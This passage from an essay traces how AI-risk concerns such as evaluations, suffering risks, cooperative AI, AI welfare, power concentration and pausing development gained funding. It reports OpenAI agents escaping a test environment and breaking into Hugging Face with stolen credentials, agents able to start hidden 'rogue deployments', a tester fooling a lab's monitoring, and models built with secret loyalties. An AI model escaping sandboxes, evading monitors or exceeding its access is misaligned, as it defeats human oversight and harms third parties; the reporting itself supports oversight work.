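Governments had never adopted ARC's concern on its own, so these changes were not simply a departure from an original aim. The declaration that countries signed at Bletchley in 2023 put loss of control alongside deliberate misuse, and also mentioned disinformation. ChatGPT had such broad effects that it drew in officials with many different worries, any of which could become the priority when the government changed.

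### Evaluators in demand

Barnes's group has stayed closer to its original focus. It left ARC and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, in December 2023. METR now describes its purpose on its website as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It used to list finding new security flaws among the things AI would one day be able to do, but removed that because AI can now do it.

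In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments, all raised in the previous six months. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of people rather than money. It then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. If every employee earned that much, $71 million would cover the payroll for about four years.

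The six months of fundraising began in February, so most of them came before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from an isolated test environment, might otherwise look like another triggering event. METR investigated it with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems.

METR had also anticipated the problem in an assessment it published in May, based on access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected sturdier ones to become more plausible within months. A METR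 researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught him almost at once if it had also monitored his notes.

The Hugging Face attack changed what companies would agree to. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before its release was not enough, because it could be dangerous while only its developer was using it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, makes the same case and cites the attack as evidence, since the trouble arose long before the final version. Apollo adds that a model may recognise a test, and that much depends on the company's own procedures.

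In September 2026, as part of a wider call to slow AI development, Anthropic's chief executive pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a White House document that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". As in 2023, a proposal that specialists had already worked out became acceptable after an alarming event, but this time the American government left the details to the companies.

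More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out what the arrangement would need to be credible. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant business with the companies. They also wanted no company to own or govern an evaluator, or pay it according to its findings. METR already refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier lab employees, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. METR's named supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, so some government money now goes to a group whose work preceded that funding.

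OpenAI's first attempt was mixed. In October it fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but argues that the agreements don't give the assessors the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. Goodfire is an odd case under the open letter's conditions because Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, owns some of Goodfire's shares.

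Better access won't settle how much the tests can prove. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood said that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest systems well, and that results get less reliable as systems of several agents replace single models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove in public.

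The original aim therefore survived best at METR, which existed before ChatGPT and could raise its own money. METR could keep working on loss of control while governments renamed their institutes, and it had years of experience when companies wanted help in 2026. But it can examine the most advanced models only if their developers give it access, and no US law requires them to.

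## Suffering risks, cooperative AI and AI welfare: three concerns with overlapping origins

Private donors paid for most of the early work on suffering risks, cooperative AI and AI welfare, and one Swiss nonprofit has funded all three. Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible futures that contain more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can avoid harmful conflict with each other and with people. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, for example because they can suffer.

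Someone who worried in 2013 about vast future suffering also had reason to care about cooperative AI and AI welfare. Powerful AI systems might cause suffering by threatening each other, and if AI systems can suffer, a future full of them could contain many victims. By 2026, cooperative AI had a foundation with trustees from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a frontier lab employed people to work on AI welfare, but most paid work on suffering risks still took place at one small charity in London.

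### Shared donors and advisers

That charity, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly the Foundational Research Institute, started in July 2013. Volunteers did all its work that year, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to CLR's *Transparency* page. Brian Tomasik, one of its early researchers, asked in a 2014 paper whether programs that learn from rewards matter morally. CLR published a research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI at the end of 2019, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020). The paper that made cooperative AI an academic topic came a year later. People in the s-risk circle had therefore written about both cooperative AI and AI welfare before either had much funding.

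Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and was called Polaris Ventures from July 2022 until early 2025. It had about $200 million in assets in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. In 2021, staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began advising it on grants. Partly on their recommendation, it provided $15 million for a new Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and invested in Anthropic, according to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. It also gave CLR about $1.24 million, according to a footnote in *CLR's Annual Report 2021*.

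Several people have had roles at more than one of the organizations involved in these transactions. Ruairi Donnelly chaired CLR's board while the Cooperative AI Foundation listed him as a prospective trustee. The team that set up the foundation consisted of three CLR employees. Lewis Hammond, a summer fellow at CLR in 2021, is now the foundation's research director. Jesse Clifton, who ran CLR until January 2025, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of the foundation.

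AI welfare overlaps less with the other two concerns. Macroscopic has funded it, but philosophers had discussed the subject for decades without help from the s-risk circle. The researchers who wrote the founding paper of cooperative AI also came from outside that circle, mostly from DeepMind. The clearest link between the three concerns is a shared donor and its advisers, with much less overlap in who wrote their main texts.

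### Suffering risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent £1.72 million in 2022, £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million (about $3 million) in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. The 2024 total overstates its research effort, because about £1 million of it was for rent, repairs and write-offs of its London office and equipment while CLR was giving up the lease. Staff cost about £857,000 that year, according to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), which also gives the office costs.

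The Center for Reducing Suffering, the other organisation that works mainly on s-risks, is much smaller and has historically spent about $125,000 a year. In its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked for $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time people, and said all its money came from individual donors. It isn't fully independent of CLR, because its co-founder Tobias Baumann was a trustee of CLR in 2024.

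Even so, s-risks have probably crossed the $10 million threshold for a funded cause. CLR's income from 2022 to 2024 was £8.73 million, or roughly $11 million. Counting all of it overstates s-risk funding in those years, since some of CLR's research would interest anyone working on AI safety, but the figure also leaves out everything CLR received before 2022. The concern took about eleven years to pass the threshold, and it still hardly qualifies as a field because only two organisations are devoted mainly to it.

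Most of CLR's research has dealt with conflict between AI systems. An AI might threaten to cause suffering because its opponent wants to prevent it, then carry out the threat when the opponent refuses to give in. One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal: before any bargaining starts, people give their AI something worthless to protect and make it respond to threats against that object as it would to threats against people. A threatener can then win the same concessions by threatening the object, and if bargaining fails, nobody gets hurt. A change that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining goes, is called a safe Pareto improvement. A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the AI really cares about the substitute. CLR plans to turn the idea into requests that AI companies could act on, but warns that some attempts to promote such bargaining might undermine it.

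It is hard to get funding for an idea that might backfire. At the end of 2021, CLR judged that its best candidates for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet safe to try. The evaluators who tested GPT-4 could offer the British government a procedure they had already used, but CLR had no equivalent. It also thought that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm, so it left much of its research unpublished. This concern is reasonable, because a hostile party that learns what others dread most could use it to threaten them. But unpublished research can't attract academics or become a landmark text.

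CLR's predecessor had also agreed to be careful about its tone. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on two sets of guidelines for discussing the long-term future. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019) was for people focused on suffering. In a passage that the philosopher Simon Knutsson quotes, it recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning that the future could be bad overall. Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* asked everyone else to pay more attention to the concerns of people focused on suffering. MIRI, 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and Nick Bostrom all endorsed Beckstead's guidelines.

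Knutsson, who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, connects the guidelines with a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and describes them as part of a pattern of suppressing debate. The Effective Altruism Foundation saw them as cooperation that would build trust between people with different values. When it defended the arrangement in a forum thread, one commenter still found the trade a little asymmetric. Both descriptions can be true. The people who wanted a flourishing future had far more money and better-known institutions, so a request to avoid pessimism restricted the s-risk side more than the matching request restricted them. CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

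Money was sometimes short as well. In its fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) reported cutting that year's budget by 30%, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts. But donations that year ended up exceeding spending by about £1 million, and CLR ended 2024 with reserves worth more than a year of its planned spending. So a lack of money can't be the only reason the concern stayed small. Staff departures and leadership changes also slowed CLR in 2024 and 2025.

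### Cooperative AI and its endowment

In December 2020 Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The paper is about situations where several parties could all do better by working together but may fail to, from merging on a motorway to trade and pandemic preparedness. It divides the skills cooperation requires into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions such as rules and markets. Economists and computer scientists already studied each of these. A researcher could work on cooperative AI without believing that superhuman AI was near or that the future might be terrible.

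A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, took place the same year. On 4 May 2021 several of the researchers announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in the journal *Nature*, backed by a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic. Cooperative AI thus became a funded cause on the day its first dedicated organisation was announced, less than five months after its landmark text, compared with about fifteen years for AI safety as a whole.

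Macroscopic's advisers at CLR had published their own agenda on conflict between AI systems a year before the paper, so the paper probably wasn't what persuaded the donor that the problem mattered. It gave the donor and advisers an academic version of a problem they already cared about, along with well-known people to run an organisation. The prospective trustees were Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Donnelly and Dario Amodei, whose new company was also backed by Macroscopic. The same people probably wouldn't have formed a board for a foundation with "astronomical suffering" in its mission statement.

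Reframing also changed the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes its aim as improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all, and some of the research it funds has little to do with suffering. Its grant list includes $213,707 to Harvard for a project on AI in humanitarian crisis negotiations. But the original worry remains, in more technical terms. The foundation wants what it calls differential progress, meaning that skills that help everyone improve faster than skills that also make an AI better at deception or threats. It notes that a system able to commit itself to an agreement could also commit itself to a coercive threat. It has funded a project at Uppsala University on measuring how good AI systems are at coercion, and unpublished work by CLR on whether training an AI on games where one side's gain is the other's loss makes it spiteful. Some of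 the money that CLR helped to direct has therefore gone to CLR.

A single large commitment freed the foundation from searching for grants every year, but $15 million is a small endowment. Spending only 4% a year, to preserve the capital, would provide $600,000. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* page, its first major grant was $500,000 for the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon to which Macroscopic was giving $3 million directly. Supporting PhD students for years would quickly use up the rest unless the foundation spent its capital.

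In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation stopped paying tuition and living stipends to new PhD fellows. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. A student without other funding can't live on that, so the fellowship now mainly helps people who would have been doing a PhD anyway.

In June, before the cut, the foundation had announced a much larger programme with partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered up to $1 million per project for research on the dangers of large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners. Proposed topics included simulated marketplaces for testing agents and ways to monitor whole populations of them. The call came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging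 Face, so it wasn't a response to that attack. The foundation is most likely saving its own money while steering larger sums from partners, so the cut may not be a sign of decline. If that's right, the endowment's most valuable result may have been an organisation that Google DeepMind and a British government agency were willing to work with.

### AI welfare before and after 2024

The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked in 1964 whether robots could deserve civil rights. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that if an artificial mind had the same psychological features as a human one, being artificial would not be a reason to treat it worse. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that governments ban research that might create artificial suffering, with the ban lasting until 2050. None of this work created a full-time job for anyone to work out what to do about actual AI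 systems.

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues made AI consciousness easier to research in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They used scientific theories of human consciousness to list features that a conscious system should have. One theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so a researcher can check whether an AI system has a similar mechanism. They concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method relies on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of, and many philosophers and neuroscientists reject that assumption.

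The philosopher Jeff Sebo started a programme on the minds of animals and AI systems at New York University in 2022. In May 2024, it received an endowment of $5 million from The Navigation Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, and $1 million from Macroscopic (Daily Nous, *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center*, 2024). Only part of that money counts towards AI welfare, since the programme also studies animals.

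A hire and a report made AI welfare widely known a few months later. In September Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to work on it, the first such job at a frontier lab. In November Long, Sebo and colleagues, including Fish and the philosopher David Chalmers, published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a joint report from the NYU centre and Eleos AI, a new nonprofit led by Long. They argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious, or capable of setting and pursuing goals in a way that matters morally, though they didn't claim that any system was already conscious. They concluded that companies should acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for signs of these capacities, and prepare policies. These first steps are modest, since a company can take them without deciding whether its products have feelings. The obvious objection is that a "realistic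 possibility" could justify worrying about almost anything, and how strong that objection is depends on how much weight one gives to disputed theories of consciousness.

Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. The following month it released Claude 4 with a 123-page safety document, 22 pages of which dealt with whether the model might matter morally. That page count comes from *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025), in which Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview Philanthropy announced the Digital Sentience Consortium on 28 May. Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund offered fellowships for research and career changes, as well as money for applied projects. Freitas-Groff wrote that he had long thought the area "seriously overlooked" and that interest was now growing.

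The largest known gift came four months before Anthropic hired Fish, so the donors didn't wait for a lab to take the subject seriously. The first dedicated grant programme came after the hire, and Freitas-Groff cited Anthropic's document as evidence of interest, so the company's involvement may well have helped the programme. Anthropic could also change its models, and in August 2025 it let some of them end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution for the models' welfare.

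Funding for digital sentience work is still modest. After the consortium closed its first round, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* page advertised about $2.5 million in vetted projects that still lacked funding. METR, by contrast, had money but lacked people. Neuromatch's *AI Sentience Scholars*, a 2026 training programme, took eight to ten people and let each apply for up to $8,000, for a maximum of $80,000 in direct support. The charity EA Funds opened its new fund for AI work to digital sentience, but expected the topic to receive only a small minority of grants. Total commitments probably passed $10 million in 2025 or 2026, depending on how much of the NYU endowment one counts, but the published grants are not enough to confirm this.

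The most prominent opponent inside the industry has been Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that there was no evidence of consciousness in current systems and that research on their welfare was premature and dangerous. He feared that people would mistake machines that seemed conscious for ones that were, and then demand rights for them, so he wanted developers to avoid building systems that seem conscious. Long and Sebo's group also worried about people attributing feelings to machines that have none. But they wanted research to identify those machines, whereas Suleyman thought the research itself would encourage the mistake. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer his position, because a product with its own interests might be harder to sell, copy and delete.

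Another response is to make sure AI systems can't be conscious. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has started Bicameral Labs to pursue this, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. One possible method is to remove the parts of a model that resemble mechanisms of human consciousness. Claude has one such part, but removing it would damage the product because Claude can't reason over several steps without it. Anima Labs, which applied for money in the same grant round, has nearly the opposite outlook. Its founders think current models are psychologically complex and that companies harm them by training them to show less emotion. Donors who want to fund AI welfare therefore have to choose between groups with conflicting goals.

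### Why they ended in different places

The three concerns drew on some of the same people and the same donor, so comparing them resembles an experiment. But nobody assigned the conditions, and several changed at once.

| | Suffering risks | Cooperative AI | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early statement | By 2013, in the circle that founded CLR | 2019 agenda by CLR's predecessor | Putnam, 1964 |
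| Landmark text | None with a wide academic readership | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, December 2020 | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, November 2024 |
| First dedicated organisation | CLR, 2013 | Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | NYU programme, 2022, shared with animals; Eleos AI, 2024 |
| Large funder | Macroscopic, with smaller sums from others | Macroscopic, 2021 | The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic, 2024 |
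| Frontier lab | No known hire for the concern | DeepMind already employed most of the paper's authors | Anthropic hired Fish, September 2024 |
| Passed $10 million | By 2024, counting all of CLR's income | 4 May 2021 | Probably 2025 or 2026 |

No outside event triggered the funding of s-risks or cooperative AI. The spread of chatbots after 2022 probably helped AI welfare as a cause, but it was too gradual to date precisely.

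A committed donor alone can't explain the difference, since s-risks had the same donor. In 2021 Macroscopic gave CLR about $1.24 million and committed twelve times as much to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Macroscopic's advisers cared about s-risks, but they evidently expected a large sum to do more good in a form that universities and companies would accept.

Academic framing therefore looks more important. Cooperative AI fitted into game theory and computer science, and AI welfare into the philosophy of mind and animal ethics, so professors could work on either without leaving their disciplines. S-risks did not fit into an established discipline in the same way. The subject also had a reputation for pessimism, because many of its advocates prioritize reducing suffering over other values. People who agree that vast suffering would be terrible may still be reluctant to join a group whose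 members might doubt that humanity's long future is worth having, and donors who hope to secure that future have an obvious reason to hesitate.

A willing employer seems to matter, though the evidence is less clear. Labs have hired people from the s-risk circle for other work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2021, joined OpenAI the following year to work on governance and forecasting. Labs have also taken up CLR's research when it concerned current models. CLR says it contributed to research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to act maliciously in general (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on that research. CLR cares about malicious models because they might deliberately cause suffering, but a lab can want the problem fixed for other reasons.

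That example suggests another explanation, that cooperative AI and AI welfare gave researchers something to study immediately. They can let AI agents bargain in a simulation or examine Claude for signs of distress, but they can't observe a future catastrophe. On this view, s-risk research was held back more by having nothing to study than by a lack of respectability, although the two are hard to separate because academics are drawn to problems they can test.

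CLR's caution about publicity may also help explain why the suffering-risk field has stayed small. The Center for Reducing Suffering provides a rough comparison, because it promotes the subject openly through a fellowship, weekly essays and books, yet it has remained tiny. Caution alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause. But in late 2025 the center was still only exploring applications for external funding, so institutional donors may never have had much chance to refuse it.

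The three cases are also not independent. The s-risk circle used its influence with its main donor to build up cooperative AI, so part of what looks like the failure of s-risk as a cause contributed to the success of cooperative AI. It is unclear whether this trade was worthwhile by the circle's own standards. The foundation's research on agent marketplaces and shared infrastructure could make threats between powerful AI systems less likely, or it could turn into ordinary work on making software agents reliable, which companies have good reason to fund anyway.

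## Extreme power concentration and slowing AI development: two recent concerns

Two other concerns were still changing quickly in 2026. Extreme power concentration is the worry that a small group could use AI to take or keep control of a state. Slowing AI development means holding back the most advanced systems, or at least preparing ways to do so. Nobody yet knows how either will turn out, so hindsight distorts their histories less than those of AI safety or the campaign against autonomous weapons.

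### How AI could help a small group seize power

The key text on power concentration is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published on 15 April 2025. Forethought is a nonprofit with offices in Oxford that studies how society could handle very capable AI.

People who want to seize a state have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, officials and judges, who can refuse an order, resign or warn the public. If AI systems do most of these jobs, a plotter needs far fewer people to cooperate. Forethought's researchers worried about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer networks. The leaders of an institution could deploy a workforce of such systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, and governments might adopt the model without noticing. Or a few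 people could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

Forethought judged that a coup was most likely to come from heads of state, military officials or the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that one was possible even in an established democracy. It recommended rules for how governments use AI, closer oversight of the leading projects, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

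Extreme power concentration differs from misalignment because the AI does exactly what somebody wants. Research that makes models more obedient wouldn't prevent a coup carried out with AI, and might make one easier.

The remedies are difficult too. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* suggests checking a model's weights against an independent registry, so that nobody can secretly swap in an altered version, but warns that governments could misuse such checks to control what companies train. It also seeks research on AI that follows the law, and mentions the case of an order that looks valid but that a court would later strike down. A model that refused the order would be overruling the government based on its own prediction of the court's decision, while one that obeyed would offer no protection against a coup by officials whose orders look valid.

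Longview admits it lacks detailed forecasts of how power might become concentrated, but it thinks steps that would be hard to reverse could plausibly happen within five years.

### The case for a longer list of causes

In October 2025 William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism who works at Forethought, argued that the movement should take on more causes. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, most work so far has gone into misalignment, partly because a few early writers made a strong case for it. Other problems that advanced AI could cause, such as dictatorship, control of automated armies and disputes over what rights to give digital beings, have had much less attention. Forethought hopes to do for these problems what Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others did for AI risk, where it believes good ideas won out "surprisingly quickly".

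That reading of the history is generous. Karnofsky had accepted the basic argument about misaligned AI in 2007, but his organisation didn't make its first AI safety grant until 2015. Forethought also picks its examples from research that succeeded. But its argument doesn't depend on how quickly past research succeeded. If early research is cheap, a funder can afford many failures for each concern that grows, and Forethought's own research costs little compared with the field it hopes to start.

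### How a career-advice listing works

The career adviser 80,000 Hours publishes ranked lists of problems with a detailed profile of each. It also reviews careers, runs a job board and talks to applicants individually. Someone who accepts its ranking can therefore read about a problem and apply for work on it without leaving the website.

80,000 Hours looks for the problems where one more person can do the most good, comparing them by scale, neglectedness and how much progress extra effort would bring. This should favour concerns that haven't yet attracted money. Its job board, however, can only advertise jobs that somebody is paying for. Effective Altruism's similar *Opportunities Board* listed Longview's call for proposals while it was open. Such listings can help funders find people, but only once there is funding to advertise.

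It's hard to measure how much this advice matters. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Field-building projects include fellowships, courses and events as well as career advice, and 80,000 Hours has an interest in the result. The survey reached only people who had ended up in the field. Still, it is better evidence than a count of website visitors, because respondents were describing a decision they had made.

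### When power concentration was listed

Of the listings, only the power concentration profile has a firm date. Hadshar (2025) first published the profile, *Extreme power concentration*, in April 2025, the same month as Forethought's report, and updated it that December. When she announced the full profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she described it as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. By then 80,000 Hours had ranked the problem second on its list.

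The first grants came before the listing. According to Northwestern University's notice of the call, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals on the subject by 15 September 2024. It offered up to $4 million in total and chose 13 projects, ranging from technical work to investigative journalism, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. Longview's larger call closed in July 2026, after the listing, and may lead to the biggest grants.

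But the listing was hardly an independent judgement. Hadshar had co-written Forethought's coup report, and MacAskill had co-founded 80,000 Hours. Forethought says that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new ranking. 80,000 Hours lists Forethought and Coefficient Giving among its main sources of advice for assessing problems. These ties don't make the ranking wrong, and it would be odd not to consult the few specialists on the subject, but the report and the listing should count as roughly one endorsement.

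For most other concerns in this comparison, the date of the first listing would have to come from archived copies of the 80,000 Hours website, because 80,000 Hours revises its pages and its main list has no dates. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* introduced what was then its longest profile, on AI risk, in 2022. That was seven years after Elon Musk's pledge took AI safety funding past $10 million, but 80,000 Hours had already given advice on the subject, so the profile doesn't show whether the listing or the funding came first. The 2026 main list is still informative because several funded causes aren't on it.

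| Concern | Place on the main list in 2026 | Passed $10 million | Listing before or after the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety as a whole | Core problem, as "power-seeking AI systems" | 2015 | Unclear; the long profile came after |
| Autonomous weapons | No entry of its own | Not established | Nothing to compare |
| Interpretability | No entry of its own | By May 2024 | Money came without a separate entry |
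| Dangerous-capability evaluations | No entry of its own, though "catastrophic AI misuse" overlaps | November 2023 | Money came without a separate entry |
| Suffering risks | Emerging priority | By 2024 | Unclear |
| Cooperative AI | No entry of its own | May 2021 | Money came without a separate entry |
| AI welfare | Emerging priority, as "moral status of digital minds" | Probably 2025 or 2026 | Unclear |
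| Power concentration | Core problem, profile from April 2025 | Not established | After the first grants, before Longview's call |
| Slowing AI development | No entry of its own | Not established | Nothing to compare |

Interpretability, evaluations and cooperative AI are approaches to a problem rather than problems themselves, so 80,000 Hours may recommend them in its profile on power-seeking AI or list jobs in those areas on its job board. The table fairly tests only whether a concern needs its own entry, and these three evidently didn't.

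### Has power concentration become a funded cause?

The answer is probably yes, but the published sums aren't enough to prove it. The Future of Life Institute's programme accounts for at most $4 million. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives its 2026 budget as $4.1 million, or $5.1 million if it could raise enough to expand. Even with the larger budget, the total is at most $9.1 million. That overstates spending on the concern, because Forethought also works on space governance, the character of AI systems and possible deals with them. But it leaves out whatever Forethought spent on coups in 2025.

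Whether the concern passes the bar therefore depends on Longview's call, which offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible. Longview announced no total. Ten grants of $1 million each would take the concern past the bar even without counting Forethought's budget, whereas ten grants at the bottom of the range would add only $1 million.

The number of people working on power concentration is also small, at a few dozen by Hadshar's estimate. Forethought's smaller budget would pay for about 13 full-time staff across all its subjects, and the organisation planned to hire at least three researchers. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered newcomers seed funding, introductions and help setting up projects. Longview offered career grants, typically for about three months, to people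 such as law professors, former military officers and journalists who wanted to move into the area. No frontier lab is known to have hired anyone specifically to work on power concentration, though Forethought says it advises staff at some of them.

One possible trigger was the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Longview's twelve priority areas overlap with the dispute, as they include surveillance, autonomous weapons and the limits companies set on what they supply to governments. But Longview doesn't cite the dispute, and Forethought's plans for 2026 already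 included military command structures. The dispute more likely served as a vivid example for an existing argument than as its trigger.

Longview and Human Rights Watch also worry about autonomous weapons for quite different reasons. Longview mainly wants to fund work on who would command future armies of machines, and compliance with the laws of war falls outside its main interest. Work on most of the campaigners' concerns would therefore not qualify for its funding.

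### From "pause" to "pacing"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, but there was no agreed way to enforce one. Specialists were already working on that problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the same year, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that, when a model fails, all of them stop related work until safeguards are in place. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey was small, and its question did not define "sufficiently dangerous", which is where most of the disagreement would lie.

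In October 2025 the Institute published a letter with a broader demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. The letter had far more signatures than any statement from inside the industry, but its signatories couldn't slow AI development themselves.

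On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

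On 28 July employees of several AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

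The signatories asked for much less than the 2023 letter had. They said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

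Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admires the letter's wording, which let people sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or merely conceivable, and without endorsing any view about human extinction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed among themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

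Nate Soares of MIRI found the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that its vague wording hid the scale of the danger. He thought a reader would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Soares is right that the wording is ambiguous, though a statement in his terms would surely have had fewer signatures from Meta. In July the companies adopted only the idea of being able to slow AI development, and it would be a mistake to count that as support for the 2023 pause or for the ban.

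Firmer proposals followed in September. On the 4th three state legislators, Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California, urged the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he promised to admit independent evaluators and called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, the only one of the three steps it could take alone.

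### How much did the Hugging Face break-in matter?

On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The models had been trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. They found an unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

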